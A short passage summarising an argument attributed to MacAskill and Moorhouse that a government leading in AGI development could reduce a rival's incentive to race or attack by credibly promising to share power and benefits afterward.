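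MacAskill and Moorhouse think the leader could make its advantage less threatening by credibly promising to share power and benefits after it builds AGI. Such a promise would give the rival less reason to race or attack, whether alignment is easy or hard. Because it is difficult to make the promise credible, a government that wants to preserve its lead should work on this first, while it still needs its rival's cooperation.
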